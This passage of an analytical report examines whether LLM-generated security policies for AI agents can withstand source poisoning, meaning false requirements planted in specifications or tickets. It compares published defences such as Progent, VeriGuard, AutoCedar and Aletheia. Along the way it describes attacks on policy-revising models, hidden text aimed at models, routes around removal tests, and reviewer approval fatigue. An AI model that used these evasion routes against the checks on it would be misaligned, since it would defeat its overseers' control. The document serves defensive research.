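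These results are good, but they don't measure the approval step. In the main runs, Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts didn't change which policies took effect. The results are mostly due to the model that wrote the policies. The first policy, with no later changes, already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent.

A separate comparison did vary the approval step. Refusing every expansion was more secure than approving them all, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But the researchers assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would never accept a malicious address.

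Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. At that rate, a company that regenerated the human-resources policy 50 times a year would have to approve three expansions. The real number would probably be much higher, because teams often edit a specification to make the product do something new, and most new features need a new permission. AgentDojo's updates instead happen during a single task, when the agent mostly learns details that narrow its choices, such as a recipient's name.

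Regeneration could also cause false alarms. Progent's model revises the existing policy, but some generators would start again from the documents. If one of these phrases a condition slightly more loosely than last time, the policy becomes more permissive without any document edit to explain it. It makes sense to give the generator the current policy and ask it to change only what the edited passages require.

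Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, reran Progent on part of AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write and revise the policy. Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. They also wrote an attack aimed at the model that revises the policy, disguising the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised. It succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time, possibly because the gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent. But with the defence, the agent completed 27.1 percent of its tasks under attack instead of 45.2 percent, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls. A stronger model would probably write policies that interfere less with the agent's tasks, since Shi and colleagues saw no such drop in task completion with GPT-4o.

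In nearly all of these tests, the attacker's text arrived in something the agent read after the first policy was in force. They test prompt injection, which source poisoning does not require. The ASB failures come closest to source poisoning. In most of them, the generated policy allowed an attack tool because its name and description resembled those of a legitimate tool and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust. Rules that people wrote with that knowledge stopped every attack.

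### A fixed ceiling

An organisation can also set limits that no generated policy may exceed. In Progent, it does this with the handwritten generic policies, which take priority over generated ones. If several groups set policies, such as the organisation, the agent's developers and its users, Progent ranks those policies and applies the highest-ranked first.

Suppose the company adds a fixed rule that the human-resources assistant may not send records to an outside address. This permanently rules out 4 of the 12 actions. The false exception for the auditor then has no effect, even if someone approves it, and the policy still allows two actions. With both the false exception and the false definition, the policy allows four actions instead of six. The false definition still exposes open cases to the HR team because the fixed rule covers only outside addresses.

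Shi and colleagues overstate what their generic policies guarantee. They write that the combined policy can never allow more than the generic policy does:

*A*(*P*<sub>generic</sub>, *P*) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>generic</sub>)

But in the procedure they describe, a tool call that no generic rule mentions passes to the generated policy, which can allow it. The set on the left can therefore contain a call that the set on the right does not. The procedure does block every call that a generic rule forbids. A company that wants to limit what the generated policy can allow must therefore write the limit as prohibitions, because a generic policy that only lists permitted actions leaves everything else to the generator.

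*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. A model drafts rules from tool specifications, examples of legitimate tasks and records of past failures. A solver then searches for any situation in which the draft would violate a fixed security requirement, such as a ban on outbound actions that stem from injected content. If the solver finds one, the model must revise the draft. Administrators confirm the final rules before the system uses them.

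Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the tool specifications. The solver depends on this assumption because it reasons about descriptions of actions, not the actions themselves. If a false specification led the system to classify a mail tool as internal, the solver could prove that the ban on outbound mail holds even though the agent could still send such mail.

A ceiling is only as safe as the place where the company keeps it. If the company generates the ceiling from the same specification as the policy, one false sentence could change both. The ceiling also needs to be short and stable. It may have to change occasionally, for example if the company hires a real outside auditor, but if people had to rewrite it every month, it would soon become another routine document.

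### When the first policy is already wrong

Progent compares each new policy with the previous one, so it needs a sound policy to start from. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign and that the generator is given only trusted content when it writes the first policy. These assumptions usually hold for an agent that acts on its owner's request.

For the human-resources assistant, the documents take the place of the request. If the specification already contains the false exception for the auditor when the company first runs the generator, the first policy allows three actions, and those three become the baseline for every later comparison. A legitimate edit elsewhere in the specification then counts as a narrowing or as no change, so the auditor's permission passes every check. The same happens after one mistaken approval, because the expanded policy becomes the new baseline.

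In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) also assume that the policy "faithfully represents the user's intended behavior". Their system, FORGE, tracks every message and tool result that may have influenced an action. A FORGE rule can, for example, block an outgoing email if both a secret file and an untrusted document contributed to it. They prove that FORGE enforces its policy, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and records events accurately. The guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

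FORGE can also use a language model to translate written requirements into its rules, but Palumbo and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for this step. They check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement, but the false exception would pass both checks.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a system that avoids later policy changes by keeping one policy fixed for the whole task. The paper acknowledges that the system's protection then depends on the quality of that policy.

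Some researchers have considered false content and chosen to exclude it. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the source could simply change the information, and that even a person couldn't detect the change. Tiffany and colleagues make nearly the same point about the to-do list. Both groups are right that false content is a different problem from prompt injection, but because they exclude it, we can learn almost nothing about false requirements from these systems' success rates.

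A company can partly repair the baseline by starting from an empty policy, which allows nothing. Every permission in the first generated policy is then an expansion that somebody has to approve. Progent has a setting that requires a person to review the first policy as well as each expansion. The full human-resources policy, with its 60 requirements, might need a few dozen approvals at the start, which is manageable. However, this doesn't help if the approver believes in the auditor.

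### Narrowing can do damage too

Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. Narrowing is safe against leaks, but the false ban on sending records would take effect without anyone's approval and stop the assistant from doing its job. The self-learning defence that Noor and Jiang poisoned also adopted a rule that was too strict, which Progent's check would presumably have allowed.

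The check even helps the attacker here. The false ban takes effect without approval, but removing it needs approval because that expands the assistant's allowed actions from zero back to two. Someone who filed a new false restriction every week could keep the approvers busy with corrections. Tired approvers might then start accepting expansions without much thought, which would help an attacker who wanted a new permission.

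Fei and colleagues show that a system that records who wrote each rule can safely let each party lift its own restrictions, but nobody else's. If the false ban came from a single ticket, withdrawing that ticket could then remove the ban without a full approval. Any other rule that blocked the same actions would stay in force.

An organisation can also set a floor, a short list of actions that no generated policy may block. Progent's generic policies can do this too. If people at the company write a fixed permission to send employees their own resolved cases, a false ban leaves the assistant with one allowed action instead of none. This weakens least privilege somewhat, because the assistant keeps that permission even during tasks that don't need it. The floor should therefore contain only actions that would do little harm if an attacker took control of the agent.

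## Can checks and tests find a bad rule after it has been generated?

Checks find many of the mistakes a policy generator makes, but they rarely find a poisoned rule. Nearly all of them compare the policy with the documents it came from, so a rule that accurately copies a false sentence passes. To find that rule, an organisation needs tests based on something other than those documents. The most promising published method, Aletheia, removes an agent's permissions one at a time to see whether it can still do its job. It caught every attack in its first evaluation, although the evaluation was fairly easy.

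### What fixed code can detect

In the pipeline that Mondl and colleagues built, Cedar's own tools examine each draft policy for four kinds of fault:

- syntax errors
- names that don't match the schema, such as a tool that doesn't exist
- contradictions between rules
- rules with no effect, such as a permission whose condition can never be true

These checks are exact, and persuasive wording in a document can't change their results. But the false rule about the payroll contractor has none of these faults. It is well-formed, names a real mail tool, and has an effect. If the policy also banned all outside mail, the tools might report a conflict, which would at least draw attention to the ticket, but without such a ban they would report nothing.

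Fixed checks also miss most ordinary errors of meaning. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, describe a test of five such checks from their earlier system. They made 120 copies of correct policies and added one error to each, so that it gave access to something broader than the source sentence allowed. For example, a rule might open a patient's whole record when the sentence mentioned only the patient's identifier. The checks found 11 of the 120 errors.

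### Comparing each rule with its sentence

A model acting as critic can find errors like these because it compares a rule's meaning with the document's text. In a careful version built by Habib and colleagues, fixed code rewrites each generated rule as a plain English sentence. A model then compares that sentence with the original sentence and the two before it, and judges whether the original states the same rule. A few simple coded checks look for cases the model can't detect, and a person reviews anything suspicious.

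They tried this on 714 sentences from public requirements documents for health records, course registration and conference management. Their generator misread 31 of the sentences. The check reduced the number of sentences a person had to read from 714 to about 75 (10.5 percent), and these included 26 of the 31 misreadings.

However, the check does not catch the attack in the payroll ticket. The code turns the rule back into "The assistant may mail case summaries to the contractor", and the model finds that this matches the ticket.

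A false definition would probably work even better. If a document states that open cases count as resolved, this system would most likely record that as a containment, meaning that one category lies inside another. The model checks only rules that grant, forbid or require an action, so it would skip the containment. It would check the rule about sending resolved cases, but that rule still matches the genuine sentence it came from.

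### Proofs against constraints from the same request

*VeriGuard* uses mathematical proof, which ought to be the strongest check of all. It starts from a user's safety request *r* and a description *S* of the agent. One model call writes the policy code, *p* = *G*(*r*, *S*). Another writes a set of constraints, *C* = *H*(*r*, *S*), which consists of conditions that must hold before the code runs and conditions that must hold afterwards. A program called a verifier then tries to prove

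{*C*<sub>before</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>after</sub>}

The verifier tries to prove that whenever the preconditions are true at the start of the code, the postconditions are true at the end. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the model revises its work. Before this step, a model also uses the same request and description to write unit tests, which are small automatic tests of the code.

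If an attacker gets a false exception into the request, changing *r* to *r′*, the code becomes *G*(*r′*, *S*) and the constraints become *H*(*r′*, *S*). For the human-resources assistant, the code would allow mail to the contractor, and the constraints would require that mail go only to company addresses or to the contractor, so the proof would succeed and be valid. The unit tests would probably include a message to the contractor that has to get through.

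*VeriGuard* acknowledges that its proof is only as sound as the user's own check that the constraints match what the user meant. When no user is available, the system resolves ambiguities in the request by choosing the most plausible interpretation, which does little to stop a believable falsehood. At run time, a model also extracts the values the policy code needs from the agent's text, and the proof doesn't cover extraction errors. The experiments don't clearly show how much the proof adds. In a test that added the system's parts one after another, attack success had already fallen to zero before the proof was added.

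Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, fix the target before a model writes any policy. Their system calculates two sets of requests: a floor, which the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which it must not exceed. With *A*(*P*) again standing for what policy *P* allows, the requirement is

floor ⊆ *A*(*P*) ⊆ ceiling

Cedar's analysis tool checks whether the policy allows too much or too little, and it covers every possible request, not just a sample. If the policy fails either check, the tool returns an example, and the model has to tighten or loosen the policy accordingly. The model can't make the policy pass by changing the target it is checked against.

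The floor and ceiling still come from the requirements document. The system breaks the document into small conditions, and a reviewer approves each one beside its source sentence. If the specification for the simplified human-resources assistant contains the false exception for an outside auditor and the reviewer accepts it, the floor and the ceiling both contain three actions instead of two. A policy that correctly left the auditor out would then fail the verifier's check, and the system would instruct the model to loosen the policy to include the attacker's permission.

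Vatsa and colleagues concede that the policy matches the organisation's intent only as far as the target does. Their reviewer can be a person or another model. This choice matters because a person might recognise that the auditor is fictitious, but a model that judges each condition against the document cannot.

### Ordinary errors that can hide an attack

Policy generators make many mistakes without an attacker. The single-prompt test by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, in which 5 of 8 prohibitions came out wrong, is too small to give a reliable rate, but two larger tests give a better idea:

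| Test | Cases | Wrong with a simple method | Wrong with the researchers' full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, prohibitions | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Vatsa and colleagues, whole policies | 200 | 68 (34.0%) | 22 (11.0%) |
| Habib and colleagues, single sentences | 714 | about 75 (10.5%) | 31 (4.3%) |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Vatsa and colleagues count a policy as wrong if it decides even one possible request differently from the reference, and their 22 failures include 3 cases in which the system returned no policy. They used GPT-6-Luna for both methods, so the errors aren't limited to older models.

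At the rates in the last row, a human-resources policy with 60 requirements would contain two or three wrong rules with the better system and about six with the simpler one. An engineer who notices an odd permission to mail a contractor will therefore suspect a mistranslation, usually correctly, and look up the source sentence. If an attacker planted the permission in the source document, that sentence matches the rule exactly, so the engineer concludes that the generator translated it correctly and moves on.

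Automatically generated tests can also miss a bad rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy generate the policy and its tests from the same extracted parts of the sentence. Their software then reads the conditions in the finished rule and adds any missing values to the test request, so that the rule will allow it. This prevents useless test failures, but it also lets a rule with an invented extra condition pass. They plan to have different models or people write the policies and the tests, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes.

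### Tests written by a different model

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses that separation. The system reads a software project's code, comments and documentation and works out who should be allowed to do what. Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the policy and repairs any errors found by the policy language's official checking tool. GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2 then reads the same material and writes test requests, each with an expected answer of "allow" or "deny" and the lines that support it. The system runs the policy on these requests and reports every disagreement.

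They tried it on 228 public projects that use one of three policy languages, Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego:

| Language | Developers' own policies that fail the official check | Generated policies that pass after repair | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 55.7% | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| OpenFGA | 40.6% | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Rego | 52.7% | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

The high failure rates for the developers' own policies overstate how many rules are wrong. In one large project, the only fault was a missing configuration file. It is more useful to compare the last two columns. Repair makes nearly every policy valid, but a valid Rego policy still gives an unexpected answer to about one test in five. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to the number of conditions behind each decision.

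Two people also checked a sample of 390 tests by hand and accepted between 91.5 and 96.9 percent of them, depending on the language, so faulty tests cause some of the disagreements. Even the combined tests from both test-writing models exercised only 71 to 75 percent of the generated Cedar rules, and a bad rule that no test exercises can't cause a disagreement. The whole process takes about five minutes per project and costs between $0.55 and $1.57.

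Using a model from a second company is a good way to catch the first model's misreadings, but it doesn't help when both models read the same falsehood. Mostofa and colleagues warn that errors in the policy and the tests may be correlated for this reason. One of their examples shows how this could happen. In a bookstore application, publishers may view only their own books, but a comment in the code says that a publisher called Dante may access one of William's. The policy allowed this, but the test expected a refusal. The system reread the evidence, found the comment and changed the test to expect access.

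That was the right correction, because the comment was genuine. An attacker who could add a similar comment would get both the exception and a test that requires it. The people who checked the sample would probably have approved that test too, since they judged each test against the same project files. The system gives code priority over comments when they conflict, which would stop some false comments but not one about something the code doesn't cover.

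Comments also matter more than one might expect, given that computers don't execute them. In 12 Cedar projects, leaving out the comments reduced agreement with the tests from 91.9 to 55.9 percent. Part of that drop comes from the test design, because the test writer had read the comments.

### Removing permissions one at a time

In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method that checks whether the agent needs a permission, regardless of whether the permission matches the document. They designed it for the instruction files of coding agents. (This is not the Shi who led the work on Progent.)

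Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The method works as follows:

1. A model lists every permission the file asks for. Here there are three: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server. Fixed code checks the list for errors of form, and a further check compares it with the file to catch invented or missing permissions.
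2. The system builds a sandbox that grants all three permissions plus whatever the renaming itself requires.
3. It builds three more sandboxes, each with one of the three permissions removed.
4. The agent does the same job in every sandbox, starting each time from a fresh copy of the project. It still sees the instruction to upload the archive, but in the restricted sandboxes it can't carry it out.
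5. Ordinary software tests check whether the function has its new name and still gives the right results.

If the agent succeeds both with and without a permission, the job didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file. Checking a file with *n* requested permissions takes *n* + 1 runs.

One more condition is necessary, because permissions can overlap. If the file asks for access to a folder and also to one document inside it, taking away the document permission changes nothing, as the agent can still open the document through the folder. Let *C* be the full set of permissions, *C*<sub>−*p*</sub> the set without permission *p*, and *A* the operations each one allows. The method draws a conclusion only when

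*A*(*C*<sub>−*p*</sub>) ⊊ *A*(*C*)

In words, removing the permission must really have taken something away.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 314 attack files from an existing collection and 85 harmless files, 80 of them from real projects. It flagged all the attack files and 3 of the harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 3.5 percent. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. They did not measure time or cost for the attack files, which may cost more to test if they request more permissions.

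These results are excellent, but the problem was easy. Every run used the same job, renaming one function, which needs almost no permissions, so nearly anything an attacker wants will stand out as unnecessary. The runs also used only one model, GPT-5.5, and the attack files contained prompt injections, not believable false requirements. The method doesn't depend on the wording, so it should work on false requirements too, but nobody has published that test.

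The low false alarm rate is harder to interpret. Real instruction files often call for things that a simple renaming doesn't need, so three alarms is fewer than one might expect. Some of those things may have been covered by the basic permissions that every sandbox grants. The method also raises no alarm when the agent fails the job with all its permissions, because there is then nothing to compare. The paper doesn't break down the 82 files that raised no alarm, so some of them may be untested.

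### Why the tests must come from somewhere else

As Shi and colleagues state, the method depends on people specifying the software tests independently of the file under inspection. Otherwise, the file could define the job as unfinished until the archive is on the server. A test based on that definition would fail whenever the upload failed, making the upload look necessary. The basic permissions must also be specified independently, or the upload could be included among them simply because the file lists it as a prerequisite.

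If a generated policy and any test of it both come from the documents *D*, then replacing *D* with a poisoned version *D′* corrupts both. The policy and the test still agree, so the test doesn't find the bad rule.

Automated attack testing has the same weakness when it starts from the policy documents. *Policy driven agentic red teaming*, a project by Azmat, Pandraju and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, turns the documents that govern an agent into simulated attacks on it. From one document for a customer-service agent, the system extracted 27 risks and generated 31 attack scenarios. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent obeys its rules, and it saves people inventing each attack by hand. But if the document permits mail to the payroll contractor, such a system has no basis for treating that mail as a leak.

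The table shows how the false payroll rule would fare under each kind of check:

| Check | What it compares the policy with | Origin of that standard | Likely result for the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's tools | Grammar, schema and the other rules | The language and the tool definitions | Passes, unless it conflicts with a ban |
| Habib and colleagues' model judge | The source sentence | The poisoned document | Passes |
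| *VeriGuard* | Constraints and unit tests | The poisoned request | Passes |
| Vatsa and colleagues' floors and ceilings | Approved conditions | The poisoned document and a reviewer | Passes, unless the reviewer objects |
| Mostofa and colleagues' test requests | Expected answers | The poisoned project files | Passes |
| Shi and colleagues' removal test | Success at a real job | Tests written separately | Flagged, if no job needs the permission |

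A company could apply the removal test to its own policy. For the human-resources assistant, the HR team would write perhaps 200 typical requests, such as an employee asking for the outcome of a closed case, and describe a good result for each. Many of these requests would fail if the assistant lost permission to mail case owners, but none would fail if it lost permission to mail the contractor, and somebody would have to explain why that permission exists.

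Testing a policy could take fewer runs than testing an instruction file. A poisoned instruction file contains instructions to misuse the agent's permissions, while a false permission in a policy usually goes unused until an attack. With 40 permissions and 200 jobs, the full method would take 41 × 200 = 8,200 runs. The company could instead run the 200 jobs once and list the permissions the assistant never used, which would leave a much shorter list to test or question.

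Another option is to have someone write a second policy without seeing the first. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tried this in a system of four cooperating agents. Before any action, code checked a signed approval and then looked the action up in a policy. When the attacker held the signing key, only the policy lookup stopped the attacks, and it stopped all of them. They explain that a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted.

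Safin and colleagues' original policy copied the benchmark's own answers about which tasks were safe, so its success proved little. They therefore wrote a short list of permitted actions by hand, without using those answers. This list gave the correct verdict on all 60 tasks and let no unsafe action through. However, they point out that the same group wrote both policies, so the agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Two teams in one company could also share a mistake, especially if both had read the false ticket.

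Tests that are independent of the specification are valuable because an attacker has to corrupt both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting a falsehood into the specification and a separate 5 percent chance of getting it into the list of test jobs. If the company generates the tests from the specification, the attacker succeeds 5 percent of the time. If the two chances are independent, the attacker succeeds only 0.25 percent of the time. Real chances are rarely so independent, since one stolen account may give access to both files.

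For this reason, the ticket tracker is a poor source of test jobs. Records of the assistant's past conversations are better because they describe real work, but anyone who talks to the assistant can add to them. Old tests are probably the safest. If a test from January checks that the assistant refuses all outside mail, it will fail when a ticket from March adds an exception for the contractor. The test protects the company only if nobody changes it to match the new policy.

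Independent jobs also reveal false bans, which a removal test alone would miss because it only takes permissions away. If a false document forbids the assistant from sending any records, most of the 200 jobs fail at once. Noor and Jiang's breadth test for their self-learning defence is similar, except that a model invents the legitimate requests.

### What would still escape

A bad rule can do harm using only permissions the job needs. A coding agent has to be able to edit code, so an instruction file that makes it write insecure code doesn't need to grant any unusual permission. The agent passes the software tests as long as the program works, and the removal test finds no unnecessary permission.

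The test can also miss an overly broad permission in the human-resources assistant's policy. The assistant needs permission to send resolved cases to the HR team. If a false definition has widened "resolved" to include open cases, the permission still looks necessary, because the test removes it entirely and ordinary jobs fail. To find the excess, someone would have to split the permission into one for each case status and test those separately, which requires more runs and some idea of where to split.

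A legitimate permission can look useless if the test jobs don't include the one that needs it. Suppose the assistant needs a permission in one job out of 500. A random sample of 200 jobs then has about a 67 percent chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of including no job that needs it. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and treat a flag as a sign of excess access for the tested job, not as proof of bad intent.

Attackers can exploit this by describing a malicious permission as "for the annual audit". The permission will fail the removal test, but so will genuine permissions for year-end work, and a company used to approving those despite the failure may approve this one too. Adding a year-end job to the tests helps only if the person who writes it knows whether an outside auditor takes part.

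**Attackers who adapt.** The 314 attack files came from an existing collection, so none of their authors was trying to beat this test. The method has several openings for someone who is:

- Two requests can cover exactly the same access. Removing either one then changes nothing, so the method can't draw a conclusion about either. Removing overlapping permissions as a group would fix this.
- The method depends on a model to list the permissions, and that model reads the hostile file. If it misses one, the system never tests it.
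- A file can make the job fail even with every permission granted, in which case no alarm follows. A careful user would treat that outcome as unresolved and not as a pass.
- An attacker who can also change the project may be able to make an ordinary job depend on the unwanted access. The permission then really is necessary, and the test correctly reports that it is.

The last of these is the hardest to fix, because the attacker changes what staff believe the job is and leaves the test alone. In an office, an attacker might only need to persuade the HR team that case summaries have to go to the contractor every month. The team would then add that job to its list of 200 in good faith, and the false permission would pass a test that was formally independent of the documents.

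## Can human reviewers find a poisoned rule?

Human reviewers probably miss most poisoned rules unless they already know the facts that the false document gets wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Published studies instead test whether people understand access rules, notice flaws in code or refuse dangerous commands. People often fail these tests even when the evidence is on the screen, whereas the ticket about the payroll contractor contains no evidence that the contractor doesn't exist.

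"Review" can mean reading the source document, reading the generated policy, or approving a single change.

### Reading the source document

Someone who reads the source document has the most context, often including who wants a permission and why. But there seems to be no published figure for how often such readers notice a false requirement, and people misread even short, clear rules. In an experiment in *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020), Austrian social network users read a simple privacy policy that they couldn't skip, then tried to reproduce it seconds later. Most got it wrong, and those whose policy contained a threat to their privacy tended to misunderstand that threat more often. Engineers would presumably do better than these consumers, but specifications are also much longer.

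Reviewers can't question text they can't see. Ticket trackers and document editors usually display formatted text, which can omit comments in the underlying file. An author can also hide text by writing it in the background colour or using characters with no visible shape. A model that receives the raw text processes all of it. Khan's feature request for Copilot and the hidden text in Azure DevOps both relied on this kind of difference between what a person sees and what a model receives. Those texts were commands to an agent, but an attacker could hide a false requirement in the same way.

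Converting a document can also cause a model to read something different from what people read. Kholkar and Ahuja converted every document to Markdown, a plain-text format, before their model read it. If a converter drops the line through a crossed-out requirement, for example, the model could treat that requirement as still in force. The safest practice is to show the reviewer exactly the text that the model receives, with any invisible characters marked.

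A requirement hidden in a source document still produces a visible rule in the policy. If the generator quotes its source for each rule, a reviewer who looks for the quotation in the ordinary view of the document won't find it, which is a strong sign of tampering. The attacker is therefore probably safer leaving a believable requirement visible.

### Reading the generated policy

People also find access rules hard to read. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), 41 graduate students and software engineers examined a policy for Amazon's cloud storage in which several narrow rules distracted from one that gave access to everything. Working from the raw code, 25 of them correctly listed what the policy allowed.

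They then repeated the task with PolicySummarizer, a tool that calculates exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model shorten the result. All 41 got it right. Everyone had seen the raw code first, so practice may explain part of the gain, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the number of correct answers to about 33.

The participants also compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. From the raw code, 18 recognised that the second policy added no access, compared with 39 when they used the tool. This task tested for false alarms. It doesn't show how often people overlook a new permission, because the second policy didn't add one.

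The model's short descriptions are sometimes badly wrong. The researchers also ran PolicySummarizer on pairs of policies in which the later version allowed something new. Of 340 short descriptions of the new access, 298 were exactly right, but 25 had almost nothing in common with the correct answer. The tool can detect such failures by comparing the description with the exact calculated result, which it then shows instead. That result can be hard to read, and one example ran to more than 4,000 characters.

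Even with a perfect summary, the reviewer would learn only that the assistant is allowed to mail case summaries to the payroll contractor. The reviewer would still have to find out whether that should be allowed.

The security engineers who reviewed Kholkar and Ahuja's two generated policies made only minimal changes before deploying them. Nobody had planted anything false, so this doesn't show whether the engineers would have caught a poisoned rule. They could have made equally few changes whether they checked every rule or skimmed the page. The review may also not have been thorough. Even the best model had missed nearly half of the engineers' own rules for the human-resources assistant, so if the deployed policy came from a draft like that, a careful reviewer should have had a lot to add.

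### Reviewing a change to code

A single change is shorter than a whole policy, so its reviewer can give each line more attention. What reviewers find depends largely on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method. Most of the participants had at least three years of professional experience.

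Participants asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the two flaws, made no significant further difference. Security engineers probably focus on security already, but a product manager who approves an edit to a specification may not. Asking that person whether the edit gives anyone new access would take little effort.

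Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something closer to a real attack. In August 2020 they sent faulty patches, which are small code changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe the procedure:

1. They found three places in the kernel where a vulnerability lacked just one condition, and three minor bugs whose repair could supply it.
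2. For each bug, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that looked like a repair but added the missing condition.
3. They emailed the patches without revealing who they were.
4. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and sent a correct one.

This account suggests that the maintainers missed all three flaws. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), which had accepted the paper, investigated and found the evidence unconvincing. The Linux developers had accepted none of the three faulty patches, for reasons that didn't necessarily involve the planted flaws. They accepted another patch, which turned out to be valid. The committee also found the paper's description of the experiment ambiguous and in places misleading. The experiment gives no usable detection rate, because three patches are too few and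 a maintainer who rejects a patch for an unrelated reason hasn't detected its flaw.

The experiment became better known for the objections to its ethics. The maintainers hadn't agreed to take part. In a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others objected to experiments on developers without any sign of ethics approval. They also warned that automated systems might copy a flawed patch into other versions of Linux without the later correction.

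Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process and not individuals, and that no faulty patch had entered Linux. They apologised for wasting the maintainers' time. They consulted their university's ethics board only after the experiment, and the board decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects. The conference committee later concluded that the board had received too little detail. The committee objected to the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk to important software, and said that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative.

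Not everyone thought the offence was serious. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails employers send to test staff. Another replied that a senior person authorises those tests and that employees have usually accepted such monitoring as a condition of their job. This distinction seems right, and it suggests how a company could legitimately test its own reviewers.

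Wu and Lu withdrew the paper in April 2021. In their withdrawal letter, they wrote that they should have worked with the Linux community from the start and didn't want the study to become a model for others (Wu and Lu, 2021). The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirms that the faulty patches never got past review.

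### Approving requests from an agent

People who supervise coding agents may have to approve hundreds of actions a day. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they review carelessly, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

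Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers' own files weren't at risk. People would probably be more careful with their own projects, but a rate of 13.6 percent leaves much room for improvement. The classifier might not do as well on the payroll rule, because permission to mail a contractor isn't obviously dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, approval was automatic, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request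 to run an installation script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Similarly, a request to approve "HR policy, version 14" wouldn't show the reviewer what the policy says.

Users are much more willing to reject a plan. According to Anthropic, they turn down 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage with proposals they can understand, though it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since they may just want something different. A company could make policy approvals more like plan approvals by keeping them infrequent and readable. This seems feasible if most updates only narrow the policy, as they did in Progent's tests.

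Adding a second approver gives limited extra protection. If two people each independently caught 13.6 percent of bad requests, together they would catch about 25 percent (1 − 0.864²). They would probably catch fewer if both had heard about the payroll contractor from the same colleague, because their judgments would no longer be independent.

### What could make review easier

| Aid | Published test with reviewers | Likely effect on the false payroll rule |
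|---|---|---|
| Calculated summary of what the policy allows | Yes, with 41 people | Makes the permission easy to see |
| Request to focus on security | Yes, for code | Makes the reviewer more likely to question the permission |
| List of new permissions only | Partly, in a case where nothing was new | Separates the permission from dozens of older rules |
| Plain-language reason beside each rule | None found | May help or mislead |
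| Author of the source sentence | None found | Helps if the author has no connection with payroll |
| Reviewer who knows the purpose from elsewhere | None found | Could reveal that the contractor doesn't exist |

Review by someone who knows the work a rule covers is the aid most likely to work, but it is among those that haven't been tested. A payroll manager could reject the rule immediately because they had never heard of the contractor, while a security engineer would have to ask somebody, even with a perfect summary.

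Reasons written in plain language are harder to judge. Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca writes one for each rule, and developers can ask users to approve the policy before the agent starts. Experts, possibly automated ones, have to check that the reasons match the rules. In Conseca's own example, the stated reason is that mail may go only to users on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address at the company. A reviewer who read only the reason would think the policy was stricter than it is.

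A false requirement may also come with a convincing reason. For example, a ticket might say, "The payroll contractor needs case summaries to correct salaries." This makes the rule sound more legitimate, and a model would probably copy it without detecting the attack. It would be better to show the reviewer both the reason and who wrote it.

### The missing experiment

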